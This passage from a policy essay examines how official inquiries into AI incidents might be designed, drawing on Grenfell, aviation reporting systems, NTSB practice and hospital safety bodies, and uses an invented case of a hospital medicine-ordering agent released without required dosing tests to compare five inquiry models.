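At the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, Gareth Jenkins, a former Fujitsu employee whose evidence had helped to prosecute people who ran Post Office branches, wanted the same promise. The inquiry's *Chair gives decision on witness request for undertaking from Attorney General* records that the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, declined to ask for it. He noted the branch operators' strong feeling that nothing should prejudice a criminal case against Jenkins.

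Documents got no such protection at Grenfell, so prosecutors can use any email or test report that the inquiry saw. Similarly, the Australian Act does not make a document inadmissible, though it prevents the act of handing it over from being used against the person who did so. A company such as OpenAI therefore could not shield an internal message from later lawsuits by giving it to the inquiry first.

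### What a barred report is still worth

Victims' lawyers can use an inquiry's report to work out which documents to request, even if no jury will ever see it. Before the hospital inquiry publishes its report, the families know only that the agent ordered double doses. From the report they learn that the developer had a written testing policy, which version it released on 2 March, and that the test log has no entry for that version. They can demand the policy and the log from the developer and show them to the jury without mentioning the inquiry.

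Suppose the families would win $4 million in an American court, where each side normally pays its own lawyers.

| | Before the report | After the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning | 20% | 60% |
| Average winnings | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Cost of bringing the case | $1 million | $0.5 million |

Before the report, a sensible lawyer would turn the case down. Afterwards, the developer faces an average loss of $2.4 million plus its own legal costs, so it has good reason to settle. Its insurer can make the same calculation and may charge more for next year's cover. Claimants with a strong case don't always need a report to get a settlement. Uber, for example, settled with Elaine Herzberg's family long before the NTSB reported.

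The bar does not affect both sides equally. AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation* points out that aircraft manufacturers get access to American crash investigations and a chance to comment on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely do. By the time a case starts, the manufacturer may have known the evidence for a year. An AI developer would have the same advantage, because investigators would need its engineers to explain the system.

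### Grenfell and the risk to criminal trials

Governments can act directly on the findings of an inquiry that has no power to punish anyone. In February 2025 British ministers used the Grenfell report to identify named organisations that it had found at fault, and announced investigations into seven of them, according to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025). The investigations were meant to decide whether to put them on a new debarment list. The Cabinet Office's *Debarment investigations into Grenfell suppliers paused to safeguard integrity of criminal proceedings* explains that public bodies must take account of the list when they award contracts, and must almost always exclude suppliers listed on the most serious grounds.

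According to Rayo's *Grenfell investigation into banning firms, paused* (2025), the police learned of the plan from the news, and both they and the Crown Prosecution Service objected. In July 2025 the responsible minister, Pat McFadden, paused the seven investigations until the criminal investigation and any prosecutions were over. McFadden (2025), in *Grenfell Tower*, told Parliament that the paused investigations had reached no conclusions, that public bodies could still decide for themselves whether to exclude the companies, and that convictions might allow tougher action later. The criminal case was still open in late 2026, so the condition for restarting the investigations had not been met.

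McFadden did not explain how debarment might prejudice a trial. The most likely problem is that a ban would be a second official judgement on the same conduct, announced before a jury had heard the evidence, and the companies would have had to reveal much of their defence to fight it. But the inquiry had already published its conclusions about the companies, and jurors may remember them. Defence lawyers will probably argue that this makes a fair trial impossible. No judge has had to decide this yet, because nobody has been charged over the fire.

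The police timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Greater London Authority published an early estimate that no file would go to prosecutors before late 2021. By May 2024 the aim was to decide on charges by the end of 2026, according to ITV's *Grenfell Tower criminal charge decision will not be reached until end of 2026* (2024). The police handed over their last files on 30 September 2026, and prosecutors have promised decisions before 14 June 2027, the tenth anniversary of the fire.

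Part of the wait was for the inquiry. When the final report came out in September 2024, the Metropolitan Police said in *Met responds to publication of Grenfell Tower public inquiry report* that they "cannot simply use the report's findings as evidence to bring charges". Detectives had to compare it line by line with their own evidence, which they expected to take at least 12 to 18 months, and they took two years to submit every file. In May 2026, the officer in charge said the inquiry may have slowed the criminal investigation but had not damaged it, according to Housing Today's *Grenfell inquiry 'slowed down' criminal investigation but did not damage it*.

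The size of the case explains much of the rest of the delay. The Metropolitan Police's *Met investigation into Grenfell Tower fire on track* lists 165 million electronic files and the roles of 15,000 people and 700 organisations. Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that the police sent prosecutors 12,600 pages and are spending £2 million on replicas of parts of the tower for possible trials. Nobody can say how much sooner the police would have finished without the inquiry.

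The possible charges range from corporate manslaughter to fraud. Apps (2026), in *Grenfell police investigation moves forward*, reports that only three of the 20 organisations have confirmed that prosecutors have files on them, all of them public bodies: the local council, the housing ministry and the London Fire Brigade. Apps asked several others criticised by the inquiry, and none would confirm or deny that prosecutors had a file on them. Two years after the panel accused manufacturers of dishonesty, the public does not know whether the police agree. Apps also expects manslaughter to be hard to prove against individuals, because prosecutors must show an unbroken chain from one person's conduct to the deaths. The inquiry could criticise each company's conduct without showing such a chain.

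The Grenfell panel published all its conclusions, whereas the Robodebt royal commission sealed its chapter of referrals. If the panel had waited for the trials, the bereaved would have had no full official account nine years after the fire, and perhaps for several years more. The delay to the prosecutions is a drawback, but the evidence so far does not show that publication was the wrong choice.

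When a crash leads to both a safety and a criminal investigation, European air investigators must ask the judicial authorities before running a test that might destroy evidence. If the two sides cannot agree within two weeks, the investigators may go ahead. An AI inquiry could avoid some of this conflict because logs and model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, can be copied exactly, so police and investigators could each test their own copy. Testimony is harder to share. If an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack questioned the managers who approved the restart, California's attorney general, who is also investigating, might later struggle to show that a case against them did not draw on their answers.

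### Lawsuits against AI developers

AI developers already face suits in which an inquiry's findings would matter. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and that the company had cut short safety testing of GPT-4o to release it sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility.

Suppose an official inquiry had examined that release and concluded that the testing was too short. Under a bar like the NTSB's, the jury would not hear that conclusion, but the parents could still demand the testing schedule from OpenAI and question its staff about it. Without a bar, the jury might hear the conclusion, and jurors could easily treat it as settling the question. An English judge could use the inquiry's technical explanation of how the model behaved, but could give weight to its view of the testing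 only if that view rested on expertise.

A bar on using an inquiry's findings in court protects the developer from losing a lawsuit because of conclusions that nobody tested by cross-examination and that the inquiry may have reached without applying a court's standard of proof. It also protects the investigators, who would otherwise spend their time giving evidence in other people's lawsuits and might start writing reports with those lawsuits in mind. Supporters also expect it to encourage witnesses to speak freely.

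Victims who sue must prove again what a public inquiry has already established. Families with a large claim and a good lawyer can usually do this, but people with small claims often can't, and many AI incidents cause small losses to a lot of people.

Victims of an AI system may also be unable to repeat the inquiry's work, even with enough money. Reproducing the hospital agent's error takes many runs of the version that the hospitals used, and the developer may have withdrawn it. The inquiry's test results could then be the only evidence of the defect. A rule that bars the whole report from evidence might exclude them, whereas one that bars only conclusions, findings and recommendations, like the Chemical Safety Board's, would more easily let courts admit the prompts, settings and outputs as records.

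The legal standard matters as much as the rules of evidence. Under the liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act, victims would have to prove only what the system did and what harm followed, so they would need the inquiry's test results far more than its opinion of the company.

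## Whether the prospect of blame makes people and companies less open

Laws that keep an inquiry's findings out of court are partly meant to encourage witnesses to speak freely, as is aviation's no-blame rule. If blame does make people hold back, each finding against a developer will make the next incident harder to discover and explain. That would be a strong reason for inquiries to identify causes without assigning fault.

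Candour can fail in more than one way, however. People may not report an incident, so that no inquiry ever starts, or they may say little once one has begun. The silence may come from an employee who is afraid, or from a company whose managers and lawyers have worked out what openness would cost. All of this could happen in the hospital case:

| | Nobody reports the incident | An inquiry begins, but people hold back |
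| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee's fear | An engineer sees a doubled dose in the logs and tells nobody, because she approved the update | She tells the inquiry that she can't remember who cancelled the tests |
| A company's calculation | Managers know about the dose and decide that no law obliges them to report it | Lawyers hand over only what the inquiry asks for by name |

Most of the figures come from studies of employees deciding whether to report. The case against naming developers depends more on what companies do, and the evidence about companies is thinner.

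### Protected reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit high ground, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way in the same place. The crew told their own airline, but no warning reached TWA. The crash led to the first American reporting system, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of Denmark's aviation regulator.

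Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots and other staff report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes the names. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The regulator may still record that the pilot broke the rule.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, puts the total at more than two million reports since 1975. That is good evidence that people will use a channel they trust, but it can't show how many reports they would have filed without the protection.

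The American railways copied the scheme, with NASA again receiving the reports. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Workers could use it only if their employer had joined, so protecting individuals achieved little where companies were not interested.

Denmark is a better test because its rules changed twice, in opposite directions. In 1997 the regulator had to release what pilots had reported under the country's freedom of information law. Airlines complained, the accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information, and in 1998 there were half as many reports as in 1996. In 2001 parliament voted unanimously to make reporting confidential and protect the people who reported from being punished, and the new system started that August.

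ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's paper for an international conference, describes the results. Reports from pilots rose by more than 75% over the first two years. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24% of them (roughly 870) from air traffic control. Peter Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company, said controllers had previously filed only about 15 reports a year.

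These before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the effect of protection, because reporting also became compulsory in 2001, with a fine for failing to report. The regulator gave each profession a list of events it had to report, so controllers now had to report minor slips they might never have thought worth mentioning. Reporting was also unusually low before the change. If the regulator measured the 75% rise from a year as poor as 1998, when pilots reported half as much as in 1996, they were still reporting only about 88% as much as in 1996 (0.5 × 1.75).

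The drop after 1997 is more relevant to naming than the rise after 2001, because it followed a change in publicity, and Christensen mentions no new penalty. But pilots might still have feared that newspaper coverage would lead to prosecution, and two annual totals are limited evidence.

Reporting seems to have made flying safer. Many early reports concerned aircraft straying onto runways, so the regulator ran a campaign about the problem in 2002. Reported cases in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to nine in 2006. Total reports across all categories held steady at about 3,700 a year, which suggests the drop wasn't just a result of pilots reporting less.

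The American waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that Danish staff must report within 72 hours to gain immunity, and that they lose it if the event was an accident or if they were grossly negligent or under the influence of drink or drugs. The aviation figures therefore support protecting people who report near misses, but they offer little guidance on whether an inquiry into two deaths should refrain from criticising the company responsible.

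### Blame and error reporting in hospitals

Medicine also needs reports of near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Staff could have left most of these incidents unreported without anyone noticing.

In 1996 Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, published a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-run units to make fewer mistakes, but the units whose nurses thought most highly of their managers had more recorded errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error figures, visited the units and found that staff talked about mistakes much more openly in some than in others. The most open units tended to have the highest recorded error rates, so the other units were most likely hiding errors or failing to notice them.

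The study covered only eight units, and it compared them at one time instead of changing how managers behaved. It still gives a reason to distrust low numbers of reported incidents. A developer that has never reported an incident may be careful, or its engineers may have learned not to raise problems.

Surveys point the same way but measure only intentions, which people may not act on. In one that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if lawyers could not obtain them for a lawsuit.

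Fear of punishment only partly explains why people stay quiet. *Drawing the Line*, a paper on aviation by Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, gives three reasons: they worry about looking unprofessional, they have news their superiors don't want to hear, or they fear prosecution. Banning public criticism by inquiries would do little about the first two, which depend mostly on how managers treat their staff.

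### How companies weigh up openness

Companies do not feel embarrassment, and they have lawyers to advise them on what they must disclose. Research on companies, mostly about data breaches and product defects, suggests that they follow the exact wording of their disclosure duties. When American states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about breaches fell by 13%.

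Carmakers behaved similarly when the American road safety regulator asked them about defects. They denied that the defects existed, gave confusing answers and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified. The regulator could order recalls, so this is evidence about the fear of penalties and costs, not specifically about blame.

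The risk of a lawsuit can also lead companies to write less down. In a 2023 study based on more than 60 interviews with people who deal with cyberattacks, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often run the response to a breach and tell the technical investigators not to write a report, because the company's opponents in court might obtain it. This leaves the company with less to learn from. An AI developer could likewise tell its engineers not to make notes about a misbehaving model.

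There is some evidence that secrecy is not always cheaper than openness. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes and offering them compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. Claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan at the time, so the new policy may not explain the whole decline. Still, the hospitals' openness did not lead to the surge in lawsuits that a cautious lawyer would have predicted.

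None of these studies separates the effect of a named finding from the fear of being sued. Two inquiries offer limited evidence. At the Grenfell Tower inquiry, witnesses gave evidence after the Attorney General addressed companies' fear of prosecution, even though the panel could still criticise them. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could also criticise it, but the government dismissed the board before anyone could see whether Microsoft would cooperate again.

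### England's safe space

England has tried to protect what hospital staff say to investigators without protecting the hospital's own records. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023, investigates risks to patients and may not assign blame. It can compel people to give evidence, but the law keeps what they tell investigators in a "safe space".

The protection covers information, documents and equipment that HSSIB holds for an investigation, unless they are already lawfully public. An investigator who reveals a protected interview commits an offence. The hospital keeps its own medical records and emails, which patients and courts can still seek from it.

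The UK Parliament's *Health and Care Act 2022* allows some exceptions to the confidentiality of HSSIB's investigations. If the chief investigator reasonably believes there is a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public, HSSIB may tell someone who can deal with it, but only as much as that person needs to know. Anyone else, including the police, can apply to the High Court, which may order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to current and future investigations, including the risk of deterring witnesses.

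The original bill before Parliament let coroners, the officials who investigate unexplained deaths in England, demand protected material. Hansard (2021) records an amendment to remove that power, on the grounds that staff would not trust a safe space with such a large exception. The final Act requires coroners to apply to the High Court, like everyone else.

Bereaved families and the charity Action against Medical Accidents objected that a nurse might tell investigators exactly how a patient died and the patient's family might never hear it. Since 2014, hospitals in England have had a legal duty to tell patients when treatment has seriously harmed them, so the family could reasonably ask why a national investigator should be allowed to know more than they do. Another amendment in 2021 would have let the chief investigator share findings with the patients involved.

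Courts may protect air accident evidence even after it has been shown in public. In 2015 a jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, killing 11 people on the ground. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2019, and the coroner then asked the High Court for the cockpit video. Prosecutors had already shown the video in open court, with the coroner and the bereaved families present, according to UK Inquest Law Blog's *A coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*. The judges still refused in 2022, because they wanted to preserve pilots' trust in the protection and the coroner had not shown that the official air accident investigation was flawed.

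The court's reasoning makes sense for confidential interviews, but prosecutors had already used the video against the pilot, so it is hard to see which future witness the ruling encouraged to speak. The ruling also disadvantaged the families. If an AI inquiry adopted a safe space, it could reasonably cover the engineer's account of who cancelled the dosing tests, but not the test log, because the log records what the company did and nobody needed courage to produce it.

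HSSIB's predecessor began work in 2017 without the statutory safe space, so researchers could compare how freely staff spoke to each body. Until they do, the case for the safe space rests mainly on experience in aviation.

### A legal duty to tell inquiries the truth

A government can encourage openness by penalizing silence rather than protecting people who speak. Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill takes this approach. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the Sheffield football stadium where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool fans. An independent panel found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans.

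The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) set out the duty. Public authorities and officials who have reason to think that they hold relevant information must tell the inquiry without waiting for it to ask. Once the inquiry directs them to help, they must:

- provide whatever information is likely to be relevant;
- point out what is especially significant;
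- correct errors and omissions in what they have already provided;
- in the case of an authority, supply a statement of its position.

They must do this quickly and "without favour to their own, or another person's position". Anyone who breaks the duty in order to obstruct an inquiry faces up to two years in prison. Someone who fails to give help that the inquiry directed them to give can be convicted even if they were only reckless.

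The bill would cover private companies that had health and safety responsibilities connected to the incident, or that supplied a public authority with a service that had a significant impact on the public. The ministry's example is a company whose defective software causes an event like the Post Office Horizon scandal. Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon software, would have been covered.

An AI developer would also have this duty if it sold its agent directly to a public hospital. But the duty covers suppliers only if they have a direct contract with the authority. If a small firm built the hospital's agent on a model from OpenAI, the small firm would have the duty, and OpenAI probably wouldn't unless it had health and safety responsibilities of its own. The attack on Hugging Face involved no public contract.

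The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July after a long dispute about whether it should cover the intelligence services, according to *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026). It does cover them, with a secure procedure for sensitive information. The House of Lords examined it in committee in October, and ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, a campaign page, lists the next vote for 7 December. JUSTICE's *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill* welcomes the duty as a possible answer to a culture of cover-up, but argues it will work only if someone enforces it.

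Enforcement may be difficult because a prosecutor would have to prove that a witness withheld something deliberately or recklessly, and witnesses do forget things. The duty also keeps the existing exemptions for privileged information, so someone who fears prosecution may still refuse to incriminate themselves. Denmark combined compulsory reporting with immunity, whereas the British bill adds an obligation without any new protection. That seems fair for a chief constable or a company with a legal department, but it could be harsh on a junior engineer, who may have to choose between committing a criminal offence and angering their employer.

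### Manufacturers as parties to an investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board persuades companies to cooperate with crash investigations partly by letting them take part. It designates organisations that can help, such as the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union, as parties to the investigation. Their engineers work alongside the board's staff to examine wreckage and establish facts, and the companies can propose findings. The board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause without them. Its rules bar lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people with a claim from taking part.

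The board and the companies both benefit from this. The board has a small staff, and the people who designed an engine know it best. Companies learn early what went wrong and can fix it in the rest of their fleet. Wei and Heim report that access to this information makes companies more willing to participate.

The NTSB's party system lets companies involved in a crash take part in the investigation. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a review the NTSB commissioned from the research institute RAND, concluded that this system was potentially unreliable. The companies most likely to become parties were also the most likely to be sued over the crash, so they had a motive to steer investigators towards someone else's mistake. RAND thought the danger was greatest in complex accidents where a lot of money was at stake. It did not recommend ending the system, but it wanted the board to bring in more independent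 experts from NASA, military laboratories and universities to check what the parties told it.

The board can punish a party to an investigation that breaks its rules. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. That June Boeing, a party to the investigation, gave reporters details that the board had not released. The board let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to the investigation's information. The threat of losing access works only on a company that wants to know what investigators are finding, as most manufacturers do.

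In AI inquiries, the system would get investigators help that a subpoena can't. A court can force a developer to hand over a model and its logs, but nobody can force its engineers to suggest the experiment that would explain the model's behaviour. An inquiry into the Hugging Face attack would have needed that help from OpenAI's researchers. RAND's remedy would also suit AI, since outsiders at METR and Redwood Research have already found things in such evidence that a company's own account left out.

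A board that never blames anyone can offer companies this arrangement more easily than one that assigns blame. If OpenAI's engineers spent a month helping investigators who then called OpenAI careless, lawyers for the next developer under investigation would tell its engineers to attend and answer questions without volunteering anything.

### When silence pays for an AI developer

How much naming a developer as at fault reduces candour depends on whether developers can refuse to take part. OpenAI chose to take part in METR and Redwood's review. If the reviewers had also criticised its management, OpenAI and every other developer could have refused the next review. Reviewers who rely on voluntary participation probably have to limit their findings to causes if they want developers to keep cooperating.

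A developer has less choice about what to disclose once an inquiry can demand evidence. Suppose the hospital agent doubles a dose and a nurse catches the error in time. The developer expects reporting the near miss to cost £5 million in investigations, bad publicity and lost contracts. Concealing it would cost £20 million if the truth came out and nothing otherwise.

| Rules | Chance that it comes out anyway | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting |
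| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary access, patchy logs | 10% | £2 million | £5 million |
| Compulsory evidence, logs preserved | 50% | £10 million | £5 million |
| Voluntary access, with protection for early reports | 10% | £2 million | £1 million |

With voluntary access and patchy logs, the developer does better by saying nothing. Under either of the other sets of rules, it does better by reporting. The figures are invented, but the comparison shows why public blame can either encourage or discourage openness. An inquiry discourages reporting if it criticises a company that came forward as harshly as one that hid the problem. If it saves its harshest criticism for concealment, as the Cyber Safety Review Board partly did when it criticised Microsoft's delay in correcting a false statement, it mainly discourages companies from staying silent.

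The middle row depends on the logs existing. A company that expects an inquiry to read everything it records has a reason to record less, as the lawyers in the cyberattack study advised. Compulsory evidence would therefore need the rules on preserving data that GovAI recommends.

The protection in the last row is the kind of safe harbour that GovAI wants governments to try out. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, had already proposed shielding developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, because fear of liability makes them reluctant to disclose. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, arguing that this would strengthen developers' other obligations.

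These positions are compatible if the safe harbour protects the report but not the conduct. A developer that reports a near miss within three days might avoid a fine and be guaranteed that nobody will use the report against it. The families of patients who died would keep their right to sue, using the developer's own records. An inquiry could still find that the company had skipped its tests, much as the American aviation regulator can still find that a pilot broke a rule.

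There is also a case for using separate systems to learn from incidents and to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim found that systems designed to do both were rare, because the two aims call for opposite rules. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, likewise warns against conflating information sharing with incident reporting. Its members have an interest in maximizing confidentiality, but the aviation record supports their position on near misses. Aviation's experience may not fully apply to AI, since AI developers compete more fiercely over technical secrets than airlines do over safety, and they have almost no unions to help run a reporting scheme.

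### Protecting the engineer and blaming the company

Whether a hidden incident comes out depends heavily on employees. Hiding one is riskier for a company whose engineers feel able to speak, so protecting individuals and blaming companies can reinforce each other.

AI companies have sometimes made it hard for staff to speak openly. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. California's SB 53 now forbids retaliation against employees who report certain dangers. But it covers only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who happened to notice the doubled dose might not qualify.

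*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggested considering wider whistleblower protection, which could cover staff who report that a company has broken its own safety policy even if it has broken no law. This would suit inquiries that judge developers by their published policies, because the staff best placed to know that a promised test was never run would be free to say so.

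European aviation law already treats individuals and organisations differently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) keeps the names of reporters and of the people they mention out of databases. It bars employers from punishing staff over what a report reveals, except for deliberate wrongdoing or a very serious disregard of an obvious risk. Its preamble says that official oversight should not excuse organisations from direct responsibility for the safety of their products and services. But the regulation does not endorse publicly blaming companies, since it bars using the reports themselves to attribute blame.

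In the case of the Boeing panel, factory workers had taken the panel out and put it back without the bolts that held it in place, and the company could find no record of who had done the work. In March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to senators that Boeing had not supplied the names of the team. Boeing then supplied them. A week later Homendy wrote that she was worried the attention to individual workers' names could discourage employees from talking to investigators. In June 2025 the board attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, a finding the public could understand without knowing the workers' names.

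An AI inquiry could likewise blame a company and not its employees, but this would not fully protect them. Engineers at AI companies often own shares in their employer, so they lose money if a finding lowers its value. Managers may also shift the blame to whoever approved the release by dismissing them, unless the law prevents it.

Protection for individuals also needs a limit, or senior managers will use it to avoid blame. Danish controllers lose their immunity if they are grossly negligent, and an executive who released the update knowing that nobody had run the dosing tests should not have more protection than a controller. The engineer who reported the missing tests should have much more protection than the executive.

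## Ways to design an AI incident inquiry

A legislature could choose among at least five designs for an AI incident inquiry, which differ in how well the law protects engineers and how far it exposes their employers. The mildest publishes lessons without naming anyone, and the harshest publicly finds a company at fault. Each roughly resembles an existing institution, though none of those institutions was designed with AI in mind.

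### Causes without names

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known body of this kind. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting to it after flying through a corner of airspace that a controller had meant to keep closed. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguishes "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Other pilots can learn from the report without knowing who was flying.

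A confidential reporting body like NASA's needs few powers, but it does need a law that keeps names secret and some promise of leniency, because otherwise people have little reason to report. The public can still learn from the reports, since anyone can read NASA's database and bulletins. Accascina thinks AI incident reporting should work the same way.

Part of the industry wants something similar. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, through which companies would learn confidentially from each other's AI security incidents. Red Hat, a software company that helped draft the plan, promises to share findings "without placing blame". According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would report an incident to the exchange within four business days and publish a preliminary report within 30 days, subject to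 security and other limits. Accascina objects that the plan gives nobody NASA's role. The participating organisations would run the exchange, and governments could only observe.

Removing names from a report can keep buyers from learning whether they use the system that failed. A hospital that reads "one company's ordering agent counted the evening dose twice" can't tell whether it is using that agent. So even an anonymous scheme needs an exception for continuing dangers, like the one that lets England's health investigators warn someone who can deal with a risk to patients.

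### Names without blame

An AI version of the NTSB would name everyone involved and explain what went wrong, but would not say who was at fault. It would need the power to demand logs, testimony and working copies of the model. To get engineers to volunteer ideas as well, it would probably need a law that kept its conclusions out of damages suits.

The public would learn a lot. After an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations. The board also gives information and other help to survivors and families after each accident, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

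But the board cannot make anyone follow its advice. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) told the leaders of two House committees that their bill on the collision, the ALERT Act, would not implement many of its recommendations, including one to require a collision-warning technology in aircraft. The leaders met with the board over the following weeks and had revised the bill by late March. Lawmakers might not give 41 wrong doses in one hospital group the attention they gave a fatal crash near the capital.

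Readers also tend to assign blame themselves, as Insurance Journal did in its headline about Uber. The developer then suffers much of the damage that a finding of fault would cause, but has no official accusation to answer.

### Named findings after a warning

This design follows Britain's public inquiries. The panel needs the power to compel evidence, a statute that allows it to find fault, protection from being sued, and a procedure for sending warning letters to those it plans to criticise. The public learns what happened, who fell short and sometimes what they were thinking, as it did about the manufacturers in the Grenfell inquiry.

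A British-style inquiry is slow because the panel has to support each accusation and consider each reply. Recent British inquiries have averaged nearly five years, and in that time the hospitals would have replaced the agent several times. Companies may refuse to cooperate if they are free to. The panel also disbands once it has reported, so nobody is responsible for correcting a finding that new tests later undermine.

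### One body for lessons and another for accountability

American road safety has two bodies of roughly this kind. The NTSB investigates crashes and can only recommend changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can enforce safety standards (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). The comparison is inexact because NHTSA does not write verdicts on companies' conduct.

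For AI incidents, a safety body would publish the causes, and a separate regulator or panel would decide whether the developer had fallen short. Both would need the power to compel evidence. A rule would let the safety body pass on logs, emails and copies of the model, but not interviews. The regulator or panel would therefore have to question witnesses itself, under rules that required it to warn them what was at stake.

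*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that incident reporting needs separate operators, regulators and investigators, because operators otherwise tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record, and a safety body could supply one to regulators, insurers and courts.

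The most likely failure is that the second body does nothing, as when Australia's anti-corruption commission at first declined to take up the Robodebt referrals. The public would then get an explanation with no official judgement, as under the NTSB design, but the government would be paying for two bodies. Few people can reconstruct what a thousand AI agents did, and the two bodies would have to compete for those people. Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, suggested giving one agency priority to avoid duplicate investigations.

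### Names held back until prosecutors decide

An inquiry could publish the causes at once and withhold the names and findings of fault until prosecutors have charged someone or decided not to. The Robodebt royal commission did this in part when it sealed its chapter of referrals. The inquiry would need a legal power to withhold material, and someone else, preferably a judge, would need the power to release it.

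This protects a trial and anyone whom a later investigation clears. But police inquiries into companies can take many years, as at Grenfell, and prosecutors may never announce a decision if nobody has formally opened a case. Without a deadline, the secrecy can easily become permanent. Meanwhile, the developer can bid for contracts at other hospitals whose managers know nothing about the skipped tests.

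### The hospital case under each design

In the invented hospital case, a developer updated its medicine-ordering agent without running the dosing tests its own policy required, and two patients died. The timings below assume that safety investigators meet aviation's 12-month target and that a fault-finding panel takes as long as recent British panels.

| Design | What it would publish | What the families would learn | How it could go wrong |
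| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes without names | Within months: "After an update, an ordering agent counted the evening dose twice. Replay past orders before each release." | Why the doses doubled, but not that the developer skipped its tests | Other hospitals can't tell whether they use the same agent |
| Names without blame | After about a year: the developer's name, the missing tests and the pharmacists' light scrutiny, listed as causes | What happened, and which documents to demand if they sue | The developer ignores the recommendations |
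| Named findings after a warning | After about five years: "The developer fell short of the standard it had set itself", and what its managers knew | An official judgement on the company | The next developer's engineers volunteer less |
| Two separate bodies | After about a year, the causes; later, a second report on whether the developer fell short | The facts early and the judgement afterwards | The second report never appears |
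| Names held back | After about a year, the causes; the names and findings once prosecutors have decided | Why the doses doubled, then a long wait for the rest | The police investigation drags on while the developer keeps selling |

The families do best under the third or fourth design, if the inquiry finishes. Patients at other hospitals care mainly about how soon the first warning comes, and an inquiry under any of the five designs could issue it in the first week if the law allowed it.

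### The sum behind deterrence and openness

Developers that expect to lose more from an incident have more reason to prevent one. The expected penalty for an incident is the chance that it comes to light multiplied by the loss the developer suffers if it does. Publicly finding the developer at fault increases that loss, but it may also make incidents less likely to come to light, because the developer and its staff have more to hide. Naming therefore raises the expected penalty only if it increases the loss by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of discovery.

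These figures are invented, with losses in millions of pounds:

| Rules | q | R | Expected penalty | Known incidents out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No finding of fault, voluntary reporting | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Named finding, voluntary reporting | 0.2 | 250 | 50 | 20 |
| Named finding, mandatory reporting | 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 50 |

In the second row, the government has made the consequences of exposure (R) 2.5 times as severe, but the expected penalty has fallen from £60 million to £50 million because q has dropped to a third of what it was. Naming would have broken even if q had fallen only to 0.24 (60 ÷ 250). The fall in q had the larger effect, even though q fell by only 67% while R rose by 150%.

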